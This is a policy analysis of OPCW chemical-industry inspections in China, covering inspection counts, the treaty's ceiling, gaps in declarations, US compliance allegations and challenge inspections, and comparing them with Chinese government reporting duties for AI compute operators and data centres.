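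This is probably because the 466 includes Schedule 1 inspections and the 508 does not. Britain's Schedule 1 facilities received 21 inspections between 1997 and 2022, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). If China's facilities received about as many, inspectors made around 63 visits to Chinese civilian plants in 2023 and 2024, or a little over 30 a year, which is close to the 34 in 2025.

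The 2015 and 2016 reports are also slightly inconsistent. The 2016 report lists 39 inspections for that year, but its running total is only 38 higher than in the 2015 report. For abandoned weapons, it lists 11 inspections, but the running total rises by only seven. The number of Article VI inspections in 2016 is therefore 31 according to the running totals and 28 according to the list.

The list is probably right. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2016* (2017) also counts 11 inspections of abandoned Japanese weapons in China that year, so the error is more likely in one of the running totals. The OPCW seems to have made a similar mistake in its worldwide total of industry inspections since 1997, by leaving out the 241 inspections of 2015. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2015* (2016) gives the total as 2,839, but the next year's figures imply 3,080.

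By either count, China's share of all Article VI inspections up to the end of 2016 was about 11 per cent.

### A test of the treaty's ceiling

The treaty allows at most 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year in a country with as many plants as China. If that ceiling is what holds China's number down, the two classes should add up to 20. They did so in both of the years for which China's reports give a breakdown:

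| Class | China, 2015 | China, 2016 | Worldwide, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | None listed | None listed | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 7 | 8 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| OCPF | 9 | 13 | 169 |
| **Schedule 3 and OCPF together** | **20** | **20** | **188** |
| **All industry inspections** | **27** | **28** | **241** |

The mix of the two classes changed considerably from year to year while their total stayed the same, so the ceiling probably determined the total.

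China had declared 1,387 sites in the two classes, 29 per cent of the 4,777 worldwide. If every site had been equally likely to be inspected, China would have received about 55 of the 188 inspections, nearly three times as many as it got. This estimate is rough because the OPCW weights the OCPF draw.

Almost all of the missing inspections are at OCPFs. Based on its share of the world's sites, China would have received about eight Schedule 3 inspections and 47 OCPF inspections. It actually received 11 and then seven Schedule 3 inspections, but only nine and then 13 OCPF inspections. In 2015 more than half of the world's Schedule 3 inspections took place in China. The OPCW may allocate Schedule 3 inspections first and give OCPFs the rest of the 20, although its public summaries do not describe such an order.

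Because the ceiling does not cover Schedule 2, at least 14 of the 34 inspections in 2025 must have been at Schedule 2 sites, twice as many as in 2015. That would be at least 29 per cent of the OPCW's 49 Schedule 2 inspections worldwide. Frequent Schedule 2 inspections also help explain why, in 2023, China proposed fewer repeat visits to flame-retardant plants.

### China's share and the odds for a single plant

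China received 11 per cent of the world's industry inspections in 2015, 12 per cent in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2025. Its share of the plants is much larger. In 2023 it declared 1,450 sites, of which 1,390 were open to inspection, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put these at about 28 per cent of the world total.

A Chinese plant is therefore less likely to be inspected than a plant elsewhere. The next table shows this for 2015, excluding Schedule 1.

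| | Declared sites | Inspections | Inspections per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,425 | 27 | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 7 | 6.1 |
| All members | 5,237 | 230 | 4.4 |
| All members except China | 3,812 | 203 | 5.3 |

At these rates, an average Chinese site would wait 53 years for an inspection and an average site elsewhere 19 years. The difference has probably narrowed since. China's 34 inspections in 2025 come to 2.3 per 100 sites if it still had about 1,450, while Britain's three industry inspections that year come to 4 per 100. The British figure is based on a count of organisations, which may include an organisation twice if it declared under two classes.

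The regional figures show the same imbalance. In 2015 Asia had 58 per cent of the world's inspectable sites but received 42 per cent of the inspections, while Western Europe and the countries grouped with it had 32 per cent of the sites and received 41 per cent. China has nearly half of Asia's inspectable sites but accounted for only 27 of the region's 101 inspections.

Among other large chemical producers, Japan publishes the most useful figures. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry counts about 380 inspections in the treaty's first 28 years and 17 in 2025 (*化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向*, 2026). China had received 542 by the end of 2025, so Japan's total was about 70 per cent of China's. Japanese companies submitted 550 filings on their activities in 2024, but some of these came from importers and exporters, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per plant.

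China's lead in any single year is also smaller than "first" might suggest. Six states together received half of all industry inspections in 2015. If China was one of them, the other five averaged about 19 each, compared with China's 27. Confirming that China ranks first would require the totals for the United States, Germany and India. The claim is still plausible, because the country with the most plants will usually reach the ceiling and receive its Schedule 2 inspections on top of that.

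### The pandemic years

China received 75 inspections between 2018 and 2022, an average of 15 a year, which was little more than half the earlier rate. Most of the drop must have come after the pandemic began. China received 15 in 2022, which leaves 60 for the previous four years. If it received about 28 in both 2018 and 2019, as it did in 2016, only about four took place in 2020 and 2021 combined.

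Article VI inspections in Britain also fell, from eight in 2019 to one in 2020, five in 2021 and one in 2022. The decline in China was therefore part of a wider disruption, not evidence that China refused inspections.

In early 2022 China and the Technical Secretariat agreed on a temporary arrangement for inspections under pandemic conditions. Inspectors visited 14 Schedule 2 sites and one Schedule 1 facility that year, but no Schedule 3 or OCPF sites. They evidently put the riskier chemicals first. China accepted an online inspection for abandoned weapons in October 2022, and inspectors returned in person in April 2023.

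This episode is better evidence of cooperation than the running total, because China was still restricting entry to the country in 2022 and its exceptions for inspectors, such as extra points of entry, took some trouble to arrange. However, China could decide whether to make these exceptions, since it controls the border that inspectors must cross to reach the plants the OPCW chooses.

### Who received inspectors in November 2026

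MIIT published notices on six inspections in November 2026. The numbering comes from the notices themselves.

| Plant | Place | Category | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Gas Chemical Engineering-Plastics (Shanghai) | Shanghai | 3 | 23 to 25 |
| Changshu Xinte Chemical | Suzhou, Jiangsu | 4 | 23 to 25 |
| Zhangjiagang Beixing Chemical | Suzhou, Jiangsu | 4 | 23 to 25 |
| Zhejiang Guobang Pharmaceutical | Shaoxing, Zhejiang | 4 | 26 to 28 |
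| Shangyu Yingtai Fine Chemical | Shaoxing, Zhejiang | 4 | 26 to 28 |
| Anhui Jinxuan Technology | Chuzhou, Anhui | 4 | 26 to 28 |

All six are in or near the Yangtze delta, where inspectors have long spent much of their time in China. Of the 28 industry inspections in 2016, nine were in Jiangsu, five in Zhejiang and four in Shandong. Hebei, Jiangxi and Tianjin had two each, and Ningxia, Jilin, Hubei and Shanghai had one each. Local officials in Jiangsu therefore get more regular practice at receiving a team than those in Ningxia, who may go years between visits.

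Inspectors also visit three plants in a row in Japan. Four such groups of visits made up 12 of the country's 17 inspections in 2025.

Neither notice lists the companies' owners. Except for the Japanese-owned Mitsubishi plant, readers can't tell from the notices whether private investors, foreign companies or the state control each company, so they can't work out how inspections are divided between state and private firms. MIIT could easily settle this by publishing each inspected company's ownership with its name.

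### What it means to "pass"

The two notices differ only in their names, dates and numbers. In each, MIIT reports that the companies "passed", that their declared information matched their operations, and that they had not engaged in any activity the treaty prohibits. The last statement covers more than inspectors check at a Category 4 plant, so it probably means that the inspectors found no violation.

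OPCW inspections normally find no violation in any country. The OPCW met its aims at every inspection in 2015 and 2016. It recorded an "issue requiring further attention", the more serious kind of discrepancy, at ten of the 241 industry inspections in 2015 and 19 of the 241 in 2016, or 6 per cent over the two years. Inspectors also made 179 milder observations in 2015, mostly about errors in declarations.

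If Chinese plants had such issues at the same rate as plants in the rest of the world, inspectors would have recorded one at about two of the 28 inspections in 2026, and at about 34 of the 570 since 1997. China has not published its own number. A plant with an issue could still "pass" in MIIT's sense, so an unbroken series of passes can't be used to judge how accurate Chinese declarations are compared with other countries'.

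China's Foreign Ministry writes that inspection teams have spoken highly of China's efforts, but other countries describe their inspections in similar terms. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site it inspected in Britain in 2025, and Japan describes all of its roughly 380 inspections as trouble-free.

### What "most inspected" measures

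The ranking mainly reflects the size of China's chemical industry. The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect, so a state can't raise its total by volunteering. A country with 1,450 declared sites will receive more inspections than one with 75, however willing each government is to host them.

The ceiling on Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections narrows the differences in inspection totals between large producers, since it is the same for a state with 400 of these sites as for one with 1,400. Their totals differ mostly because of how many Schedule 2 sites they have and how often inspectors return to them. China's rise from 27 inspections in 2015 to 34 in 2025 is therefore a sign that more of its Schedule 2 plants are due for visits, and is weak evidence of any change in its government's openness.

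Inspections still depend on cooperation. Over nearly three decades, hundreds of Chinese plants have let in foreign inspectors and shown them production records, with no publicly known refusal. That is a substantial achievement for the local offices and companies involved. But the other states that receive inspectors have cooperated too, so cooperation doesn't explain why China is first.

Chinese diplomats use the ranking in negotiations. The 2023 position paper cites the ranking before setting out how China wants the OPCW to change its inspections. Talks on the subject continue. MIIT reported that its vice-minister Xiong Jijun discussed reform of industry verification with the OPCW's Director-General in Beijing on 1 September 2026.

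Nearly all published figures on industry inspections in China come from the Chinese government. The OPCW's public summaries for 2015 and 2016 break down industry inspections by class and region, but not by country. They also give the number of abandoned-weapons inspections in China, and the Chinese reports give the same numbers, nine in 2015 and 11 in 2016. China also submitted its count of 75 inspections to an OPCW conference, where the Secretariat could have spotted a false number immediately. China's counts are therefore probably accurate to within a few inspections.

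The results of the inspections are much harder to check because the OPCW's reports on individual Chinese plants are not public. Britain also reports on itself, but a law requires its government to report to Parliament each year, and the latest report has a single table of every inspection since 1997, by class. China could publish the same table without revealing any company's secrets. Anyone could then check whether the ceiling has applied every year and how many of the 570 inspections were at Schedule 2 sites.

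## What declarations and inspections can miss

Neither China nor the OPCW has publicly reported that inspectors found weapons work at a Chinese chemical plant. How reassuring that is depends on which problems inspectors could have found. A company may report wrong data about a declared plant. An owner may never tell the authorities about a plant, leaving it out of China's declaration. The government itself may also hide a weapons programme.

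| Failure | Can a routine inspection detect it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data from a declared plant | Usually, if the OPCW selects the plant | Comparison with permits, other years and similar companies |
| A plant missing from the declaration | Only if it stands on a site that inspectors visit | Local surveys, permits, sales records, complaints |
| Concealment by the state | Only if the work leaves traces at a declared site | Intelligence, defectors, a challenge inspection |

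### Wrong data from declared plants

In its 2023 position paper, the People's Republic of China listed the items that the OPCW most often finds wrong in members' declarations:

- a site's main activities
- production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals
- product group codes for discrete organic chemicals
- the approximate number of plants making discrete organic chemicals, and of PSF plants

The paper's English version calls these items "falsely declared", but China probably meant "wrongly declared", because it blames different readings of the rules.

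An honest company can easily misreport its capacity. The treaty defines a plant's capacity as the figure on its nameplate or, if there is none, its design capacity. A plant that makes many products in the same reactor may have neither figure for a particular chemical. Suppose the reactor can make 2 tonnes of a flame retardant a day and the company makes it for 60 days a year. The company could report a capacity of 120 tonnes, or 600 tonnes if it assumed that the reactor made only the flame retardant for 300 days a year.

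None of these errors suggests weapons work, but some affect the OPCW's choice of sites, because its selection formula uses the number of plants and the product codes. Chinese officials check the same items before filing the declaration, but inspectors are often the first outsiders to compare it with the plant.

China asked the Technical Secretariat for a guide to declaring main activities, a method for calculating Schedule 2 capacity, standard codes for common organic chemicals and clearer criteria for classifying plant sites. Clearer rules would probably reduce honest mistakes, and they would make it harder for a company to claim that a deliberate omission was a misunderstanding.

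Another of China's proposals could make some false data harder to detect. China wants on-site chemical analysis to concentrate on higher-risk Schedule 2 sites because equipment and reagents are expensive to transport. Those sites are a sensible place to start, but inspectors have weaker rights to see documents at an OCPF, where a sample is the most direct way to find a scheduled chemical that the company did not declare.

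### Why trade figures disagree

A gap between China's declared exports and another country's declared imports often has an ordinary cause, but it could mean that someone diverted a shipment.

Suppose a Chinese company sells 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to a German buyer and ships it through Rotterdam. China might record the Netherlands as the destination. The Dutch authorities might report no import because the goods only passed through, while Germany reports importing 40 tonnes from China. China's declaration would then disagree with both the Dutch and German ones, even though the sale was lawful.

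Different cut-offs for diluted products could also cause mismatches between two countries' declarations. Order 48 lets MIIT set the concentrations below which companies don't have to report a listed chemical or get a licence to trade it. If a trading partner sets a different limit, only one of the two countries will count products whose concentration falls between the limits.

According to China's position paper, many OPCW meetings have concluded that these discrepancies come from differences in how countries compile their totals, not from neglect or deliberate falsehood. That is probably too generous to members that lack the laws to collect the data. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) says that by July 2023, 68 members, not including China, had still not reported laws covering all the basic measures,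 which include controls on transfers.

China proposed a uniform rule for distinguishing destination countries from transit countries, and clearer criteria for goods in transit at the turn of the year. It also wanted the Secretariat to put discrepancies on the agenda of national authorities' meetings, so that the countries involved could resolve them. Fewer innocent mismatches would make a real diversion easier to notice.

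Even perfect bookkeeping would miss some illegal trade. If the seller and the buyer both hide a shipment, the two countries' figures still agree. North Korea is not a member of the treaty and declares no imports. NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, a country profile by an American security non-profit, reports that China's commerce ministry has disclosed attempts by private companies to export sodium cyanide, potassium bifluoride and glass-lined equipment to Iran and North Korea. None of these goods is on the treaty's Schedules, so they would not have appeared in the trade declarations.

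### Plants missing from the declaration

Inspectors may discover an unreported workshop on a site they visit, but the OPCW can only choose sites that states have declared. The Chinese authorities are responsible for finding undeclared sites.

Xinjiang's experience suggests that finding the companies that must declare takes deliberate effort. When the region's industry department forwarded MIIT's Order 48 in April 2019, more than 20 years after the first national rules, it was still asking local offices which companies made or used monitored chemicals, and it gave them less than a month to answer. The department noted on its form that these companies were mainly, but not only, in the chemical, pharmaceutical and pesticide industries. It also asked for equipment start dates, which could show whether a company should have filed in earlier years.

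The authorities may notice a company that does not know it must report when it applies to build a plant that needs approval, or when it tries to buy a Category 2 chemical and the seller asks for its permit. Officials can also search traders' sales records for buyers who have never reported. For other chemicals, they can look up a company's products in the national catalogue of organic chemicals, but only if they know the company exists and what it makes.

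None of this works well for the small Category 4 producers that need no production permit and that Xinjiang left out of its survey. Such a company could make 250 tonnes of a food additive a year and never learn that a weapons treaty applied to it. Its absence would make the declaration less complete, although the plant would probably pose little risk.

Some plants may be missing from declarations because states disagree about the rules. OCPF declarations cover chemicals made "by synthesis", and members have long debated whether that includes biological processes such as fermentation, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Two countries with identical fermentation plants could declare different numbers of sites while both following the rules as they understand them. SIPRI also reported that China, Germany and India did not take part in a related survey.

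The national total cannot show how many plants are missing from the declarations. China reported 1,855 declared facilities in March 2008, according to NTI, and 1,425 for 2014, a fall of 23 per cent while its chemical industry was growing. Closures, mergers and the removal of plants that did not need declaring could explain the drop, but so could a rise in the number of plants missed.

In 2010 the US State Department raised a more serious possible omission, citing information about a spill of nitrogen mustard 2 at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory. The chemical causes blisters and is on Schedule 1, but it is also a cancer drug, so the factory could have had a lawful reason to make it. NTI notes that China should have declared the chemical even if it existed only briefly as a step towards another product. The case shows how a dangerous chemical could go undeclared at an ordinary factory without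 any government plan to hide it.

### China's former weapons facilities

The treaty requires members to declare their past weapons work as well as their civilian industry. According to the OPCW's declaration instructions, the past work includes every chemical weapons production facility that a state has owned or had on its territory at any time since 1 January 1946. A state must therefore declare even facilities that it demolished decades before joining.

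China declared in 1997 that it had once run a small offensive programme and had dismantled it. NTI describes the declared facilities as small-scale and "verifiably destroyed". *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion article from the state broadcaster CGTN, says China destroyed them before it ratified the treaty. Both accounts can be true if OPCW inspectors later confirmed that the facilities no longer worked.

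Inspection totals can mislead. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that more than 500 OPCW inspections have verified the dismantling of China's former chemical weapons programme. That number is probably the 508 inspections of civilian plants, such as pesticide and plastics factories, that China had received by the end of 2024. Those inspections can't confirm what happened to a former weapons plant.

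### What the United States alleges

The United States has changed its assessment of China several times:

| Year of the US assessment | What it concluded about China |
|---|---|
| 2003 | China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile |
| 2005 | China could mobilise production, but there was too little information to tell whether it had an active offensive research programme |
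| 2010 | The US could not confirm that China had fully declared or explained its past activities |
| 2011 | China had accurately declared its historical programme |
| 2012 | No compliance issue listed |
| 2018 | China not among the countries whose compliance the US could not certify |
| 2021 | The US could not certify China's compliance |
| 2024 | The US still could not certify it, because of research on drugs and toxins |

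The first five rows come from NTI, and the 2018 row comes from the compliance report by the U.S. State Department (2018). The reversal between 2003 and 2011 is a reason to be cautious about any single year's allegation. It also suggests that American officials drop claims they no longer believe.

In its 2024 report, the U.S. State Department certified that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria were violating the treaty, but wrote only that it "cannot certify" that China had met its obligations. It was concerned about research on pharmaceutical-based agents, which are medical drugs that could incapacitate or kill people if sprayed as an aerosol. Scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of such drugs, including the opioid fentanyl. Other organisations were conducting military research on animal venoms and marine toxins.

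The most recent edition appears to be from April 2025 and covers 2024. The Washington Times (2025) quotes it as saying that China's military had "expressed interest in funding the development and production" of these drugs for a range of operations. The 2024 edition mentioned only the scientists' interest. The newspaper concludes that China "appears to be violating" the treaty, but the passages it quotes describe interest and research, not a weapon or a stockpile.

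The public evidence is thin. The 2024 edition does not name the military institute, cite its scientists' papers or give dates or quantities. But it describes leaked documents about grenades designed to spread an anaesthetic in its findings on Iran, and for Russia it cites a television interview in which a soldier discussed using tear gas. The department also produces a classified version, which may contain more about China. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, criticised an earlier edition of the department's general arms-control report for offering little evidence.

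The 2024 edition does not accuse any Chinese company of falsifying its industry data. The research it describes could take place entirely outside the industry declaration system. Fentanyl is not on any Schedule and contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so the threshold for declaring it is 200 tonnes. A military laboratory working with a few grams would be far below that. China's industry declarations could therefore be completely accurate even if the American allegation is true.

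### How China answers

In talks with American officials in November 2023, China repeated that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, according to the U.S. State Department. This denial does not address the part of the allegation about research by the military.

A legal dispute also underlies the exchange. In 2021 OPCW members decided that the treaty's exception for law enforcement does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. China opposed the decision, arguing in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that the treaty lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement if the types and quantities suit that purpose, and lets them choose their own methods. On this reading, a police stock of an aerosolised drug could be lawful, so even finding one might not settle the argument.

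China's State Council Information Office says in its 2025 white paper that China "strictly fulfills its international obligations" under the treaty. The chapter on chemical weapons cites the country's declarations and inspections as evidence but does not mention fentanyl or toxins.

The United States makes a similar complaint about China's reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. China has submitted these reports every year since 1989, but the U.S. State Department (2025) says they have never mentioned two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where it believes China once made biological weapons.

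### Concealment by other members

Syria provides stronger evidence that a member can hide a weapons programme from the OPCW. It declared its programme in October 2013 and amended the declaration many times. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to resolve the gaps in the declaration. The U.S. State Department reports that samples the team took in April 2023 contained traces of several warfare agents that Syria had not declared. Syria also kept the full team out for most of that year by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert.

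The OPCW was still dealing with the consequences 12 years after Syria's first declaration. In October 2025, its Executive Council adopted a decision on destroying "any remnants" of the country's chemical weapons, according to an OPCW monthly report (2026).

Russia resembles China more closely, because it has a large civilian industry and declared Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF sites. By September 2017 it had also destroyed its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States still believes that Russia kept an undeclared programme, and cites the poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. The OPCW confirmed that both men had been exposed to nerve agents. Russia denies responsibility.

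Both cases show why a state's cooperation with routine industry inspections is a poor guide to what its military is doing, though neither is evidence that China is hiding anything.

### Challenge inspections

The treaty's answer to suspected concealment is the challenge inspection, which can also cover undeclared sites. Under Article IX, it works as follows:

1. A member sends the OPCW a request that names the site and explains its concern.
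2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. This takes three quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes.
3. The state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can't refuse the inspection.
4. The state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can still use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

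Up to 120 hours could therefore pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry, the same as the minimum notice for a routine OCPF visit. Unlike in a routine visit, however, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and the inspectors can monitor the exits themselves. Under these conditions, a reactor would be difficult to remove, but a few grams of a drug or a folder of research notes would be much easier.

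No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The U.S. State Department calls such a request an "escalatory step" and prefers to try diplomacy first. Members can also use Article IX to demand an explanation, which the other state must give within ten days. The United States and six allies did this in October 2023 over Russia's alleged use of tear gas in Ukraine. Russia replied that its soldiers' statements had been a "misunderstanding".

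A government may have other reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It might have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its choice of site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could present the result as proof of innocence and request an inspection of the accuser's military laboratories in response. The fact that no government has requested a challenge inspection in China is therefore weak evidence that China is complying. It also means that nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a large country that objected to it.

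### What a clean record establishes

The routine record deserves to be taken seriously because random visits make it hard to cheat at a declared plant. A company hiding a production line would need false logs, invoices and stock records that agreed with one another, and staff whose accounts matched them. It would have to maintain all of this every year because it couldn't predict when inspectors would come. With only 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 site, it would have little time to fix mistakes.

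This deterrent is strongest at Schedule 2 sites, which inspectors revisit every few years. At a Chinese Schedule 3 or OCPF site, the limit on visits keeps the average chance of an inspection at about 13 per cent over ten years, a risk that a company might accept.

Inspections that find nothing can still rule out widespread cheating. Suppose inspectors visited 200 randomly chosen Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, which would take ten years at China's maximum of 20 visits a year, and found no weapons work. If 1.5 per cent of all such sites, or about 21 of China's 1,387, were hiding weapons work and inspectors always noticed it, the chance of finding none in 200 visits would be 0.985^200, or about 5 per cent. It would be reasonable to conclude that fewer than about 21 sites were hiding weapons work. The real limit is less precise because the OPCW is more likely to select some sites than others and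 inspectors can miss things.

The opposing view is that these figures matter little, because a government planning a secret programme would avoid declared plants. It would need only one site and could use a military laboratory that it had never declared. Routine inspectors visit the military facilities that China declares under Schedule 1, but have no right to enter others. The system may even push such a government towards undeclared sites by making it risky to cheat at declared ones.

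Both views are right about the sites they describe. The record of routine inspections is good evidence that Chinese companies are not making chemical weapons at declared plants on any large scale, and that the government can get hundreds of companies to open their records to foreign inspectors. It is weak evidence that the list of declared plants is complete, and it provides almost no evidence about undeclared military research.

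## What Chinese compute operators already report to the state

In 2025, MIIT and two other Chinese government agencies ordered a national survey to ask commercial data centres how many AI chips they have and what share are Chinese. Officials also collect figures on computing power, racks and electricity, and some local platforms receive data every day.

Compute operators therefore report a lot, but under separate notices, statistical rules and energy laws. No single regulation appears to cover their reporting the way Decree 190 covers reporting by chemical plants. The reporting duties that carry clear legal penalties also produce little information about chips.

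### Surveys of racks and chips

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) began by surveying data-centre racks. For the 2023 round, Shanghai's economy and information commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2024) asked companies about data centres with more than 100 standard racks, including sites under construction or planned. For the 2024 round, its notice *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) gave companies a week to register each site above that size in the China Computing Platform, a national online system.

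A standard rack is a unit of power equal to 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold of 100 racks is 250 kilowatts. A server with eight advanced AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, a site with about 200 chips would reach the threshold. Companies train leading models on many thousands of chips.

The 2025 survey went further. MIIT ran it with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the state planning agency, and the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy. In Shanghai, the notice went to telecom operators, cloud companies and owners of computing facilities. For every site they had built, were building or planned to build, they had to report:

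- investment, construction and operation
- total computing power
- the number of chips and the share that were Chinese
- the number of standard racks and the share in use
- designed energy efficiency and the share of green electricity

The figures had to describe each site as it stood at midnight on 31 March 2025. Shanghai issued the notice on 17 April and required two stamped paper copies and a USB drive by 22 April. Chemical companies get up to 35 working days for their filings.

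The Shanghai commission made each company responsible for its own figures, barred most changes after submission and promised to trace errors and hold people accountable. But its notice cites no law and sets no fine. Most operators probably answered anyway, because they depend on officials for land, electricity and permits. It is less clear what could happen to an operator that refused or left out some of its chips.

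### A yearly return under the Statistics Law

The National Data Administration also runs a yearly survey of data resources, which has a firmer legal basis. The National Bureau of Statistics approved it in January 2025 for three years. It covers the large companies that the central government owns, and technology companies with revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) that spend at least 10 per cent of that revenue on developing data technology.

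These companies report their total computing power in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and the share of their servers built for AI. They give figures for the past year and an estimate for the next, much as chemical producers file past activities and forecasts. The technology companies also report how many large AI models they have. Returns are due by 28 February, and provincial data offices ask about any large change from earlier years.

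A company that refuses to file, or files false data, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan under the Statistics Law, or up to 500,000 yuan (about $71,000) in serious cases. Beijing's statistics bureau reprints these penalties at the front of its forms for the digital economy. The higher figure is ten times the largest fine for hiding chemical data under Decree 190.

The return is still a poor register of AI chips. It gives one total for the whole company, so officials can't tell which site has the computing power or which chips provide it. Manufacturers and other companies outside the technology sector must also take part if they have revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own computing centre, but their form has no question about computing power.

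Article 28 of the Statistics Law also forbids anyone to use an identifiable company's return for anything except statistics. If a return suggested that a company had bought smuggled chips, customs officers could not lawfully use it against the company. Officials who review chemical filings can act more freely on what they find.

### Platforms that collect data automatically

In January 2026 MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources to be in place by the end of the year in all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions and at "key" computing companies. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the work would be done in two batches, with checks on data quality, but did not name the companies or mention penalties. Much of the network already existed. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the first ten regions had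 connected their local platforms to the national one by August 2025.

A related project lets customers find and rent spare capacity across the country. MIIT's 2025 action plan aims to connect the "public" computing power of leading companies by 2026 and nearly all public computing power by 2028. Each resource gets a unique code through a national node before it can enter the network and the market. The regional and industry nodes are designed to include a security monitoring system that takes in live data from suppliers, platforms and applications. 李 (2026) reported in the newspaper *Securities Daily* that the regional nodes are also meant to provide data monitoring.

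"Public" here seems to mean capacity that operators offer to others. A company that builds a cluster only to train its own models could therefore stay outside this network, although MIIT might still monitor it as a key company.

The city of Xiamen has designed the most detailed reporting. Its technical specification of November 2025 sets out how computing centres send data to the city's scheduling platform:

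- the brand, model and computing power of every AI chip card, with a separate ID for each
- the name, company registration number and industry of every customer
- the computing power each customer used that day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips
- each customer's average use of processors, memory and network for every hour of the day
- the price, dates and purpose of each contract, with a copy of the document

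This is far more than the OPCW learns about most chemical plants, and it shows that chip-level reporting is technically simple. However, it is unclear from the specification whether a centre has to connect. The platform may have grown out of an earlier policy by the Xiamen city government's general office (厦门市人民政府办公厅, 2024), which wanted to schedule all public AI computing together. The policy also paid companies up to half the cost of the AI computing they bought or rented, with a cap of 1 million yuan a year each.

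Other local governments attract operators with customers or money. Shanghai's data bureau and telecom regulator invited companies to become "computing partners" by 15 June 2026. Applying was voluntary, but suppliers that joined had to connect to the city's platform and report the type and scale of their resources. Jiangxi province subsidizes computing power rented through its own scheduling platform, so suppliers outside it may lose customers to those that join.

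### Licences and electricity

A company that sells data centre services needs a telecom licence from MIIT or its provincial counterpart under China's Telecommunications Regulations. It then reports on its business every year. A company that runs a data centre only for its own use generally does not need this licence. It is unclear whether any licence holder has to include its AI chips in the annual report.

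The Energy Conservation Law also requires an energy review of large projects before construction. A government plan from July 2024 tightened the requirements for new data centres and steered large ones towards designated national hubs. A city should not normally plan another large data centre if its existing ones have been open for at least a year and fill less than half their racks.

Inspectors check energy use after a site opens. MIIT wants local officials to inspect, in principle, every company with computing facilities during 2026 and 2027, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026). Inspectors also check motors, transformers, fans and pumps, and can press companies to replace any that fall below mandatory standards.

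Shanghai's inspections cover computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts. The city's 2025 notice cites the Energy Conservation Law and MIIT's inspection rules, and provides for paperwork and site visits. In 2026, companies had to file a self-check report by 11 September. The city's list of priority sites includes steelworks and refineries, as well as a Tencent AI computing centre and four data centres run by GDS, a large operator.

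These inspections are the closest existing equivalent to a chemical plant inspection, because officials visit the site and compare it with what the company reported. But they check how efficiently a data centre uses electricity, not what it computes. The electricity figure may be their most useful result for counting chips, because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run.

### Purchases of foreign chips

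In August 2025 Reuters, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that Chinese officials had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance and asked them to explain why they were buying Nvidia's H20 chips. The officials applied this pressure in private meetings rather than through a published rule, so it isn't clear whether companies have any continuing duty to justify such purchases. The episode suggests that the government can question large buyers without first passing a law.

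The government has better routine data on Chinese chips. Electronics manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan send MIIT monthly, quarterly and yearly figures on output, sales, capacity and stock, according to Guangdong's industry department (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2025). In principle, MIIT could compare manufacturers' chip sales with the chips that data centres reported, as the OPCW compares countries' exports and imports. The limits on using statistical returns would probably restrict this to national totals. The comparison would also miss smuggled foreign chips that buyers left out of the survey.

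### The duties compared

| Duty | Authority and legal basis | Who reports | What they report | How often | Check and penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom licence | MIIT and provincial regulators; Telecommunications Regulations | Sellers of data centre services | Business and network details | On application, then yearly | Official review; fines for operating without a licence | Binding |
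| Energy review | NDRC and local offices; Energy Conservation Law | Builders of large projects | Expected energy use | Before construction | Official review; order to stop building or operating | Binding |
| Energy inspection | MIIT and local offices; Energy Conservation Law | In principle, all computing-facility companies | Electricity use and efficiency | At least once in 2026–27 | Paperwork and site visits; replacement of substandard equipment | Binding |
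| Data resources return | National Data Administration; Statistics Law | Central state companies and many technology companies | TFLOPS and share of AI servers | Yearly | Comparison with earlier years; fine of up to 500,000 yuan | Binding |
| Rack survey | MIIT; ministry notice | Sites above 100 standard racks | Racks and other site data | Rounds for 2023 and 2024 | No penalty stated | Official order, legal force unclear |
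| National computing survey | NDRC, MIIT and National Data Administration; joint notice | Operators of existing and planned sites | Chips, Chinese share, racks, computing power | Once, for 31 March 2025 | Tracing of errors; no fine stated | Official order, legal force unclear |
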